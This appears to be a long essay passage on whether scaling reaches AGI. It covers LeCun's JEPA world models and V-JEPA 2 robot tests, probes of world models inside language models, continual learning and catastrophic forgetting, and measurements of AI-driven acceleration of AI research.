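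One way to keep the encoder from producing the same output for every input is to train the system to keep the representations of mismatched pairs apart. LeCun doubts that this will work for large representations, because the number of mismatched pairs needed may grow exponentially with the size of the representation. He prefers VICReg, a method that adds two penalties. The first applies when any number in the representation varies too little across examples, which prevents constant output. The second applies when two of the numbers rise and fall together, which stops the encoder from repeating one piece of information in every position.

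The extra input z also needs a limit on how much information it can hold. If it can hold as much as s_y, the predictor can copy the answer from z and ignore x.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 uses a third remedy for collapse. The weights of the encoder that produces the target are a slowly moving average of the other encoder's past weights, and training never adjusts them directly to reduce the loss. This works well in practice, although a collapsed solution would still have zero loss. Collapse can also occur after training, and *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes recent work on repairing it.

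### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arm

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, tested the idea on real robots in *V-JEPA 2*. They first trained an encoder with a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, hiding patches of each clip and having the model predict their representations. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot arm video and a record of the arm's movements. Given a frame and a movement, V-JEPA 2-AC predicts the representation of the next frame.

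To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The software scores a possible action by the distance between two representations:

score = | predicted representation after the action − representation of the goal photograph |.

The system tries 800 random actions, keeps those with the lowest scores, draws 800 new ones close to them, and repeats this for ten rounds. The arm then makes the best move found, which is at most about 13 centimetres, and the search starts again from a new camera image.

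Assran and colleagues ran the model in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a 2024 model that they trained to imitate recorded robot movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
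| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The percentages are rough, since the robot did better at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping one, even though the longer task includes grasping. The lead over Octo is still too large and too consistent to be chance.

In one of the laboratories, the team also ran a comparison more relevant to LeCun's argument, planning in the same way with Cosmos, a video-generating model from NVIDIA. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each action, and picked up and placed the cup in 80% of attempts and the box in 50%. Cosmos took four minutes per action, even with a tenth as many candidates to choose from, and never picked up an object and placed it. Cosmos was not designed for this, and the team knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it. But the result supports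 LeCun's claim that generating every detail of a scene is a wasteful way to plan.

For the pick-and-place tasks, people divided the work into steps for the robot by supplying two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. They also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. Planning further ahead is difficult because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially and the predictions become less accurate. V-JEPA 2-AC feeds its own predictions back in as input, so LeCun's alternative also accumulates errors, a problem he criticizes in language models.

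### Language-based systems on similar tasks

We can learn little about language-based robots from the comparison with Octo, because Assran and colleagues gave Octo goal photographs instead of written instructions. Their comparison on kitchen videos was fairer. In that test, a system watches a clip that ends one second before a person's next action, then picks five guesses for that action from 3,568 possibilities. V-JEPA 2 included the right action 39.7% of the time, averaged over the types of action. PlausiVL, which builds on a language model and has 8 billion parameters, scored 27.6%. Even the smallest V-JEPA 2, with 300 million parameters, scored 32.7%. For this kind of short-range visual prediction, a model that learned from video did better than a much larger one built on a language model.

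Language-based systems were ahead on longer physical tasks in 2025. The company Physical Intelligence built π0.5 by further training a model, pretrained on images and text, to output robot movements. π0.5 cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not seen in training, following conversational instructions such as to put the dishes in the sink. It had learned from about 400 hours of demonstrations by mobile robots, plus data from other robots and the web, while V-JEPA 2-AC had 62 hours of data from one kind of robot arm. Nobody seems to have tested both approaches with the same data and tasks, so we can't tell from these results which is better.

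The approaches also combine well. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, and the combined system set records for its size on several tests of answering questions about videos. A breakthrough realist could take this as a sign that world models will become part of language models rather than replace them.

### Results from 2026

V-JEPA 2-AC failed most attempts in a harder robot test in November 2026. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 24 of 120 attempts, split evenly across six tasks. When it had to open a drawer with a cup in the way, it succeeded in only 3 of 20 attempts.

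A new planner, RS-JEPA, started from the same world model and also learned a model of the robot, which predicts which subgoals the arm can reach. Without practice it succeeded in 26 attempts, hardly better than V-JEPA 2-AC. After 360 practice episodes it succeeded in 64, though it still failed nearly half the time. With the blocked drawer, it now moved the cup aside first. The other planners had the same amount of practice, so practice alone doesn't explain the difference. RS-JEPA made progress on the problem LeCun had left open, how to choose subgoals, through a new idea rather than a larger network.

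Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* ("Yann LeCun may have the proof") that LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study on 29 October arguing that a small model with the right data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. If the result holds up, it counts against using size to measure progress, but it wouldn't show that the small model can do what the large one does with its knowledge, such as write a program.

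AMI has revealed little about its products. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, quotes Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice president for world models, as saying in September that the company was in a "research and building phase". LeCun's proposal therefore has some encouraging laboratory results, but none yet comparable to language models' mathematical proofs or day-long software tasks.

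### Architecture, training objective and data

People often describe LeCun as a critic of transformers, but V-JEPA 2 is made of them. The encoder is a transformer, and so are both predictors. In 2022 he called transformers "ideal" for representing how separate objects interact. By "architecture" he usually means the arrangement of modules in the whole system. His quarrel with language models is mostly about the other two columns of this table:

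| System | Network | What it learns to predict | Main data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Transformer | The next token | Text |
| V-JEPA 2 | Transformer | Representations of hidden parts of a video | Video |
| Cosmos | Transformer | The video itself | Video |
| Atlas | Transformer | Images, video and 3D scenes | Text, images, video and 3D |

LeCun's work does not support the claim that the transformer itself is the limit. A JEPA that reached AGI would probably contain transformers.

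LeCun's argument about the training objective is stronger, at least for video, because V-JEPA 2-AC and Cosmos both learned from video and differed mainly in what they predicted. His 2022 argument about reasoning has held up less well. He wrote that specifying a new goal for a large language model while it runs is "essentially impossible", but the models that matched conventional planners in tests by Corrêa and colleagues received each goal in the prompt. Reasoning training had changed those models' objective without replacing the transformer.

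*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports LeCun's view that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In other talks, LeCun has said that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, roughly as much as all the text a large language model trains on.

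The comparison shows how much information text leaves out, but the amount of video can't fully explain what children learn. V-JEPA 2 trained on more than 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, yet a robot using it grasped a box in a quarter of attempts. Children also handle things and see what happens, which may matter more than the number of hours.

World models also improve with scale, so companies will still want their data centres even if LeCun is right that world models should replace language models. Assran and colleagues raised V-JEPA 2's average score on six recognition tests from 84.2% to 88.2% by using more videos, a larger encoder, longer training and longer, sharper clips. *RoboJEPA* (2026) fits scaling laws for robot world models, much as Hoffmann and colleagues did for text, with a predictor of up to 8 billion parameters. The laws also held when tested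 beyond the range of the original fit. *Atlas* (2026), from the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, describes a rival model that, unlike V-JEPA 2, generates images and video, and reports that it too improves with training compute.

### World models inside language models

LeCun wrote in 2022 that the common sense of language models is "very shallow" because they have no direct experience of the world. Researchers can look at the numbers inside a network while it runs to test whether predicting text can produce a world model without that experience.

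In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, given only as names of squares, with no board or rules. The model learned to propose legal moves almost without error, even in games with an opening it had never seen, so it had not just memorised games. Li and colleagues then trained a second network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the first model's internal numbers. The probe was wrong for less than 2% of squares. When the researchers edited those numbers so that a disc changed colour, the model began to propose moves that were legal on the altered board. This is good evidence that it used an internal board to choose its moves.

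Full-sized language models contain something similar. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) that a simple probe could read the approximate latitude and longitude of cities and landmarks from inside Llama 2, Meta's language model. Larger versions of the model gave more accurate positions, as an optimist about scaling would expect. The probe was much less accurate for places within New York City.

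Keyon Vafa and colleagues found larger defects in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map that best explained their answers contained streets that do not exist, some of them passing over other streets. When the team closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%, although a driver with a correct map would have found another route.

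In a 2025 study, Vafa and others trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions extremely well. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which differed for each sample of solar systems. Predicting what happens next does not guarantee understanding why it happens. For most of the seventeenth century, Kepler's laws likewise described the orbits accurately, though nobody had a theory of the force behind them.

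Together, these experiments refute the claim that predicting the next token can only produce surface statistics. They also support LeCun's suspicion that the resulting world models can be patchy where training did not require more. The training data is partly responsible. Vafa and colleagues found that transformers trained on random moves formed more accurate world models than those trained on sensible moves, perhaps because their training covered a wider range of situations. Developers can therefore reduce this defect without a new architecture. Language models can also make up for a poor internal world model by writing one down, as GPT-6 Astra did when it worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in its notes.

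### Bakshi's argument that scaling cannot be enough

Some sceptics make a more general claim than LeCun's, that no amount of scaling could produce AGI whatever the experiments show. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, gives one of the more careful versions. Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, lists 23 properties that any general intelligence would need and draws them from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. One is symbol grounding, a connection between a system's symbols and the things they stand for. The argument runs roughly as follows:

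1. General intelligence requires all of these properties.
2. They belong to different levels of description, and none of them reduces to another.
3. Progress at one level is therefore not, in itself, progress at the others.
4. Scaling is progress at the computational level only, so scaling alone cannot produce general intelligence.

The first premise is uncertain, because humans are the only example of general intelligence we have. Bakshi acknowledges this and tries to separate what any intelligence would need from what people happen to have. But the argument depends most on its last step. Two abilities can have a common cause even if neither reduces to the other. Grammar doesn't reduce to arithmetic, yet training a single network to predict text improved both. To rule out scaling, Bakshi would have to show that more training cannot cause progress at the other levels, which is a claim about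 how training works, not about levels of description. The argument would also rule out too much, since Bakshi concludes that no single architectural advance can produce AGI either, which would include LeCun's. Bakshi makes five predictions and states what would refute each, so the position is easier to test than most claims of impossibility.

Bui relies on a different premise, that neural networks are "static function approximators". A single pass through a trained network is a fixed calculation, but a reasoning model repeats that calculation thousands of times, using its earlier output as input. The fixed circuits of a computer processor can run any program in much the same way. The word "static" is more accurate about learning, since a model's parameters normally stay the same after its release, however much it is used.

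## Learning on the job: the ability most often called missing

An employee who has maintained a program for years can fix it much faster than an equally skilled newcomer. In METR's first study of task lengths, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to resolve issues in METR's own code. A language model starts each job much as the contractors did, and because its parameters stay fixed, a year of such jobs doesn't give it a maintainer's expertise. Researchers use the term continual learning for the missing ability, which is lasting improvement from experience after release. It is central to the breakthrough realists' case, and Hobbs and colleagues name it first among the areas where AI still lags behind people.

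### What a model keeps from one session to the next

Models do adapt within a session. A model's context is all the text it can draw on when it writes the next token, and a correction early in the context can improve everything after it. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, gave an example in a June essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). When he wrote an essay with a model, its early suggestions were bad, but they improved after he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result. When the session ended, the model lost everything it had picked up about his style.

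Patel spent over 100 hours trying to get models to do simple jobs for his podcast, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated their work five out of ten and kept his human editors, who had become very good by noticing small things for themselves. He compares using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written instructions to the next student, who has also never played.

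His rating is one user's opinion of the models of early 2025, but the underlying limitation has lasted longer. *Why We Need Continual Learning*, an investors' essay (Aubakirova and Bornstein, April 2026), still describes models whose knowledge is "frozen into their parameters". Companies have practical reasons to leave it frozen. Millions of customers share one set of parameters, so a lesson from one customer's work would change the model for everyone, and the company would have to test it again.

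### Why new training can erase old skills

A neural network stores many skills in the same parameters, so training it on something new can damage skills it learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that involved adding 1, then on sums that involved adding 2. As it learned the second set, it quickly lost the ability to do the first.

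A model with only two parameters, a and b, is enough to show the cause:

output = a × x₁ + b × x₂.

Suppose the model should answer 10 when both inputs are 1, and does so with a = 5 and b = 5. Training it next to answer 9 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0 changes only a, which rises to 9, because b doesn't affect this answer. The new answer is right, but the old one is now 14. Setting a = 9 and b = 1 would have made both right, but nothing in the new training led the model to keep the old answer.

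The usual remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones. That works, but it makes every update expensive, especially if each customer needs a separate version of the model. A method that Demis Hassabis and others at DeepMind published in 2017, elastic weight consolidation, does without the old examples. It adds a penalty for changing parameters that an earlier task relied on:

loss = loss on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

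Here θᵢ is the current value of parameter i, and θᵢ* is its value after the old task. Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that parameter, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A network trained this way learned several Atari games in turn with much less forgetting. However, the method protects old skills partly by making the network learn less. In the two-parameter example, the method would leave b at 5 and a somewhere between 5 and 9, so both answers would be wrong.

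Rich Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, thinks the problem is "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He points to the ideas behind continual backprop, a method that keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units. In a 2024 study, his group trained ordinary networks on a long series of image tasks. Their accuracy on each new task fell from 89% early in the series to 77% by the 2,000th, and continual backprop prevented the decline. But those networks were losing the ability to learn, which is a different problem from forgetting what they had learned. Sutton also has a stake in the answer, since he co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously.

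### How much practice people need

Even a model that forgot nothing would be slow to learn a job if it needed thousands of examples of everything. Researchers call a learner more sample-efficient if it needs less data. By the age of 13, a child has heard or read at most about 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times as many. That ratio exaggerates the difference in sample efficiency, because the model learns far more law and chemistry than any teenager knows, and the child also learns from sight and touch.

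Evolution may also have given people a head start. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel that this could explain why people learn to see and move so easily. He doesn't think it can explain why they also reliably learn mathematics and coding, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared them for, so he suspects that people "might have just better machine learning, period".

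Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He says today's models are like the first student, because companies train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

Sutskever also points out that a teenager learning to drive can tell immediately how well it is going. Training a model to reason, by contrast, usually rewards only finished attempts. A value function, which estimates partway through an attempt whether it is going well, would let the model learn sooner, as a chess player learns from losing a piece without waiting for the end of the game. But Sutskever thinks it would only speed up training that could succeed without one. He considers the fundamental problem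 to be that models generalise much worse than people, and says he has ideas about the cause but cannot discuss them publicly.

Patel argued in *The sample efficiency black hole* (June 2026) that it isn't clear models have become much more efficient at learning from training data in recent years. He thinks companies have mostly given them much broader and better data. If so, Chollet's objection to benchmarks applies, and an employer can infer little from a rising score about how fast the model would learn a skill missing from its training.

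Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel's 2025 essay, sees the difference between how people and models learn as one of degree. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each adjustment, he argues, but they are improving at both. He still takes the gap seriously, because he thinks a model that learned as much as a person from each example, with the same amount of computation, would become vastly superhuman on the computers companies already have. He estimates that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, far fewer than a large training run uses.

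### What Sutskever, Hassabis and Patel expect

Sutskever divides recent AI history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He thinks another age of research has begun, "just with big computers", and doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. In the November 2025 interview he said that current methods would go some distance "and then peter out". According to The Decoder, he softened this three days after the interview appeared, writing that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. The progress of 2026 fits the second statement much better than the first.

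Ilya Sutskever expects a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. It would begin like a gifted 15-year-old, knowing little, and learn to be a programmer or a doctor by working as one. His company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), has published almost nothing that would let outsiders judge whether it is close to building such a system. In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment that would give SSI about ten times as much compute, and quoted Sutskever as saying that SSI has research "worthy of scaling up". SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) noted that the company had not yet released any notable models or papers. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be near, but no release seems to have followed. NVIDIA saw the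 research before investing, which is some evidence that the research is promising, though NVIDIA also sells the chips.

Hassabis puts more weight on scale. In December 2025 he said that companies must push scaling to the maximum, because it would be at least a key component of AGI and could be all of it. He also thought that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. At a summit in India in February 2026, he named continual learning, long-term planning and consistency among the main gaps. He said that companies train a model, freeze it and release it, but that it should keep learning from experience and adapt to the person using it.

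In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he took AI companies' spending as evidence for his view. They pay suppliers to build practice environments in which models learn to use Excel or a web browser. He argues that most of this would be pointless if the companies expected their models to learn on the job soon.

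One answer is that teaching Excel once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools but not for knowledge specific to one workplace. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that every job includes many such small judgements, which change from day to day, so nobody will build a training pipeline for each one.

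### Longer context and written notes

The simplest way to give a model experience is to keep all of it in the context. This quickly takes up a lot of memory, because the software stores intermediate results for every token. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, these take up about 330 kilobytes per token at the usual precision. A million tokens would need 330 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's parameters. Newer designs store less, but someone who reads, hears and writes 40,000 tokens a day at work would still fill a million-token context in five weeks.

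A model may also fail to use information in its context. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid a fact in texts of different lengths and asked about it in different words. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Later models may well do better, but a long context window doesn't guarantee that a model will connect an old observation with a new problem.

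Engineers therefore have models write notes. The software can load the notes into each new session, or store them in a database and retrieve only the passages that seem relevant. This is inexpensive, and people can read and correct the notes. But anything the model leaves out of the notes is lost. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked out together, because its summary of the session had left out the reason for it.

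Qizheng Zhang and colleagues measured a severe case in *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025). They had a model rewrite its whole set of notes after each task. By the 60th step the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the model's accuracy was 66.7%, compared with 63.7% without any notes. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%. The team's own method adds and edits separate items instead of rewriting everything. It beat strong alternatives by 10.6% on agent tasks without changing the model's parameters. Some of the trouble with notes therefore comes from how the model keeps them, which engineers can fix.

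In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel still argued that AI cannot do whole jobs as well as people if it has to pass text files from session to session, just as a saxophone student cannot learn from notes alone, however good they are. The analogy fits physical skills best, and much office work relies more on text. A new lawyer learns a good deal from a well-kept file, but an experienced lawyer's sense of which clauses a client will fight over may be hard to write down.

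### Retraining on experience from use

A company can also collect data while people use its model and regularly train the model on it. The scenario *AI 2027* describes this training becoming weekly and then daily, until companies find a more elegant method.

The coding tool Cursor was already updating a model faster than that in 2025. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores. Cursor used these reactions as rewards for reinforcement learning, and needed about two hours to release a new version and gather data for the next update. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them 28% more often.

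This was real learning from use, with existing methods. But Tab had ideal conditions, since it handled over 400 million requests a day and got a clear reaction to most of them within seconds. A model that advises one company on strategy gets only a few results a year, and those results depend on many things besides the advice.

### Changing the parameters while the model works

Several groups have tried to let a model absorb new material into its parameters as it encounters the material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage and write study notes, mostly conclusions drawn from it. They trained the model on these notes, then asked it questions without showing it the passage. They used reinforcement learning to reward notes that led to better answers.

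The model answered 33.5% of the questions correctly after training on the passage alone, and 47.0% after training on its own notes as well. With notes from the much larger GPT-4.1 instead, it answered 46.3% correctly. So a model can learn to write useful notes for its own training. But as it trained on one passage after another, its answers about the earlier ones got worse.

Jessy Lin and colleagues worked on that problem in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). Their model has a large table of memory slots and reads only a few of them for each token. When it learns new facts, the software updates only the slots that those facts use much more than ordinary text does. The team taught the model new facts and then measured how far its score fell on a separate set of general-knowledge questions:

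| Method | Fall in the score on older knowledge |
|---|---|
| Update all parameters | 89% |
| LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the network | 71% |
| Update only the selected memory slots | 11% |

The model learned the new facts about equally well with the selective method, so it didn't avoid forgetting simply by learning less. This is the clearest sign so far that better engineering can sharply reduce forgetting. But isolated facts are easier to store in separate slots than a skill such as judgement, which may draw on much of the network.

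Lin has since co-founded Engram, a start-up that says its models "are always training", according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. The undated essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* found no leading general-purpose model that could learn by updating its parameters during use.

### Memory at several speeds

Google's *Nested Learning* (2025), by Ali Behrouz and colleagues, changes the model's architecture. An ordinary transformer has memory at two extremes. Its attention layers take account of each new token immediately but lose it when the context ends, while its other layers keep what they learned in training but learn nothing afterwards. It has no mechanism between these extremes for turning recent experience into lasting memory.

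Behrouz and colleagues built a model called Hope with blocks that update at different rates. One block might change every thousand tokens and another every million. The fast blocks pick up details of the current task, and the slow ones change only in response to lasting patterns, which should protect older knowledge. Hope also learns part of its own updating rule.

With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training text, Hope averaged about 57% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with about 52% for a transformer trained on the same amount of text. These results show that the design is a competent language model, but not that it could learn a job over six months. The model is also tiny by 2026 standards, and many designs that beat transformers at this size have never replaced them. If Hope or something like it worked at full scale, breakthrough realists could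 reasonably claim credit, since adding compute to an ordinary transformer would not have produced it.

### The case that notes and context are enough

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts Patel and Sutskever with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that models might not need continual learning to do most of the work. He argued that their training already covers far more than any employee has learned, and that a million-token context holds what a person would take days or weeks to read. He also thought companies had a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

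Models' ability to learn from material in their context improves with scale. The 2020 GPT-3 paper found that larger models gained more from examples in the prompt. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and some sample sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. More recently, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 with its earlier reasoning still in its context. These results weaken the claim that models always need far more examples than people. Models can learn quickly from a few examples within a session, but getting them to retain what they learn after the session ends is harder.

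*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* doubts that a model can learn everything it needs in context. It argues that learning in context probably recombines concepts the model already has, while changes to the parameters could form new ones. That is plausible, but nobody has shown which jobs require new concepts rather than recombined ones.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, replied to Patel that this is mainly a systems problem. If engineers give a model the right information at the right time, its behaviour may be hard to distinguish from learning. Greenblatt thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody had yet made this easy for customers. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* argues that even models stuck at their 2025 level would have transformed the economy as people learned to build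 around them. That may be right, but economic impact is a separate question from AGI.

A commenter on Patel's December essay suggested judging all copies of a model together instead of a single one. If an AI needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, 10,000 copies doing the job and pooling their experience would gather enough in a tenth of the time a person takes. This is the optimists' best reply on sample efficiency, because it uses more compute in place of a missing idea. It works only if companies can collect the experience and turn it into useful training, which Cursor has managed for one narrow task.

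### Evidence that would decide the question

METR's time horizons cannot show whether models learn on the job, because both the people and the models start each task as newcomers. A better test would give AI systems and new employees the same unfamiliar job for six months, with the same ordinary feedback from colleagues, and measure how much each improves. A larger model may do better on its first day because its training covered more, and still learn nothing afterwards, so the improvement matters more than the starting level.

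If models with fixed parameters, good notes and a long context improved about as fast as the employees, no new idea would be needed. The optimists would also have a strong case if the models fell short at first but each generation learned faster than the last. The realists would have the better case if each generation started at a higher level than the last but stopped improving after a few weeks, however much context it had. Their case would be stronger still if frequent retraining with today's methods didn't help, or helped only after engineers had built special exercises for each workplace.

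Jobs with little shared experience would be the hardest test for the optimists. The reader who proposed pooling experience conceded that an AI could not learn to win a war this way, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. The same problem arises in less dramatic work, such as managing a company through a merger. A manager may do this only once, and has to learn from the first month's mistakes in time for the second month.

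## Whether AI systems can find the missing ideas themselves

Continual learning is a research problem, and the leading AI companies increasingly use their own models for research. Suppose a company uses its next data centre to run 10,000 AI systems as researchers, and one of them finds a way for models to keep learning after release. Scaling optimists could say that more compute led to AGI, while breakthrough realists could say that the old methods lacked an idea. Both would be right, and if the new system were no longer a transformer, the architectural sceptics would also have been right about the old design.

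This outcome depends on whether AI can do that kind of research. Experts disagreed about this at a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some took seriously the possibility of a dramatic acceleration, while others saw AI in research as a "mundane extension of existing software tools".

### Can a model invent its successor?

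Sarma and colleagues report a sceptical argument that current architectures cannot invent their successors. Its main examples of the advances needed are world models and the combination of neural networks with symbolic reasoning. If such advances take creative leaps that AI cannot reliably make, people, rather than AI systems, will have to find the new paradigm.

Toby Ord's word "hyperpolation" helps to describe such a leap. If temperature is measured at several points along a road, estimating it between two of those points is interpolation, estimating it further down the road is extrapolation, and estimating it in the fields on either side is hyperpolation. A sceptic can accept that larger models get better at interpolation and extrapolation but doubt that they will ever manage hyperpolation. Most people rarely manage it either, so a model's failures don't by themselves show a limit of its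 architecture.

The mathematical proofs of 2026 are only partial evidence against the sceptics, because people had already posed the problems. A program can test a new architecture, much as it can check a proof, by training a small model on the design and measuring its loss. This gives an AI system a score to improve. But each test uses compute, and a design that wins at small scale often loses at large scale. The loss also wouldn't show whether a model can learn a job over six months.

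The missing idea may not require much of a creative leap. Reasoning training combined ingredients researchers already had, and most gains in algorithmic efficiency have come from many small changes. If continual learning can be solved in the same way, the sceptics could be right about creative leaps but still wrong about AGI.

### What Google, Anthropic and OpenAI measured

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

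A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on a measured trend. The two statements may also be compatible. Sarma and colleagues point out that a company may need more automation just to maintain its pace, in which case AI could contribute a great deal without speeding up progress.

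Anthropic's progress seems to have accelerated. Staff from METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They found that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

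When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

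The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed. METR also thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. That fits nostalgebraist's suspicion that Claude began to improve faster then because Anthropic had adopted large-scale reasoning training.

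Employees' impressions can't settle how much AI tools speed up their work. In informal polls at Anthropic, some put the speed-up as high as 12-fold, but METR gave these answers little weight. Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier METR trial, from 2025, in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

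METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check METR's reasoning and have to trust its judgement more than usual. METR did say that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". This finding bears most directly on whether AI can find a missing idea, and it suggests that in October 2026 AI was mainly helping people carry out their own ideas.

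OpenAI reported on 18 November that its agents finished a much larger share of research tasks without help in October than in March. That should free a good deal of researchers' time, but how much faster the models improve depends on what else limits the research.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Claude writes much of the code, and some of it may be longer than necessary or something nobody would have bothered to write before. In its documentation for Claude Mythos, a model from the same period, Anthropic put the overall gain in its research and development at well below twofold.

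Even if all the extra code were useful, experiments could hold the research back. Suppose that a project takes ten weeks, four for writing code and six for running experiments on the company's computers. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, it takes half a week, but the experiments still take six. The project now takes 6.5 weeks, so it goes only about 1.5 times as fast. If coding makes up a share s of the original time and becomes f times as fast,

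speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/f).

| Coding's share of the original time | Speed-up with coding 8 times as fast | Speed-up with instant coding |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
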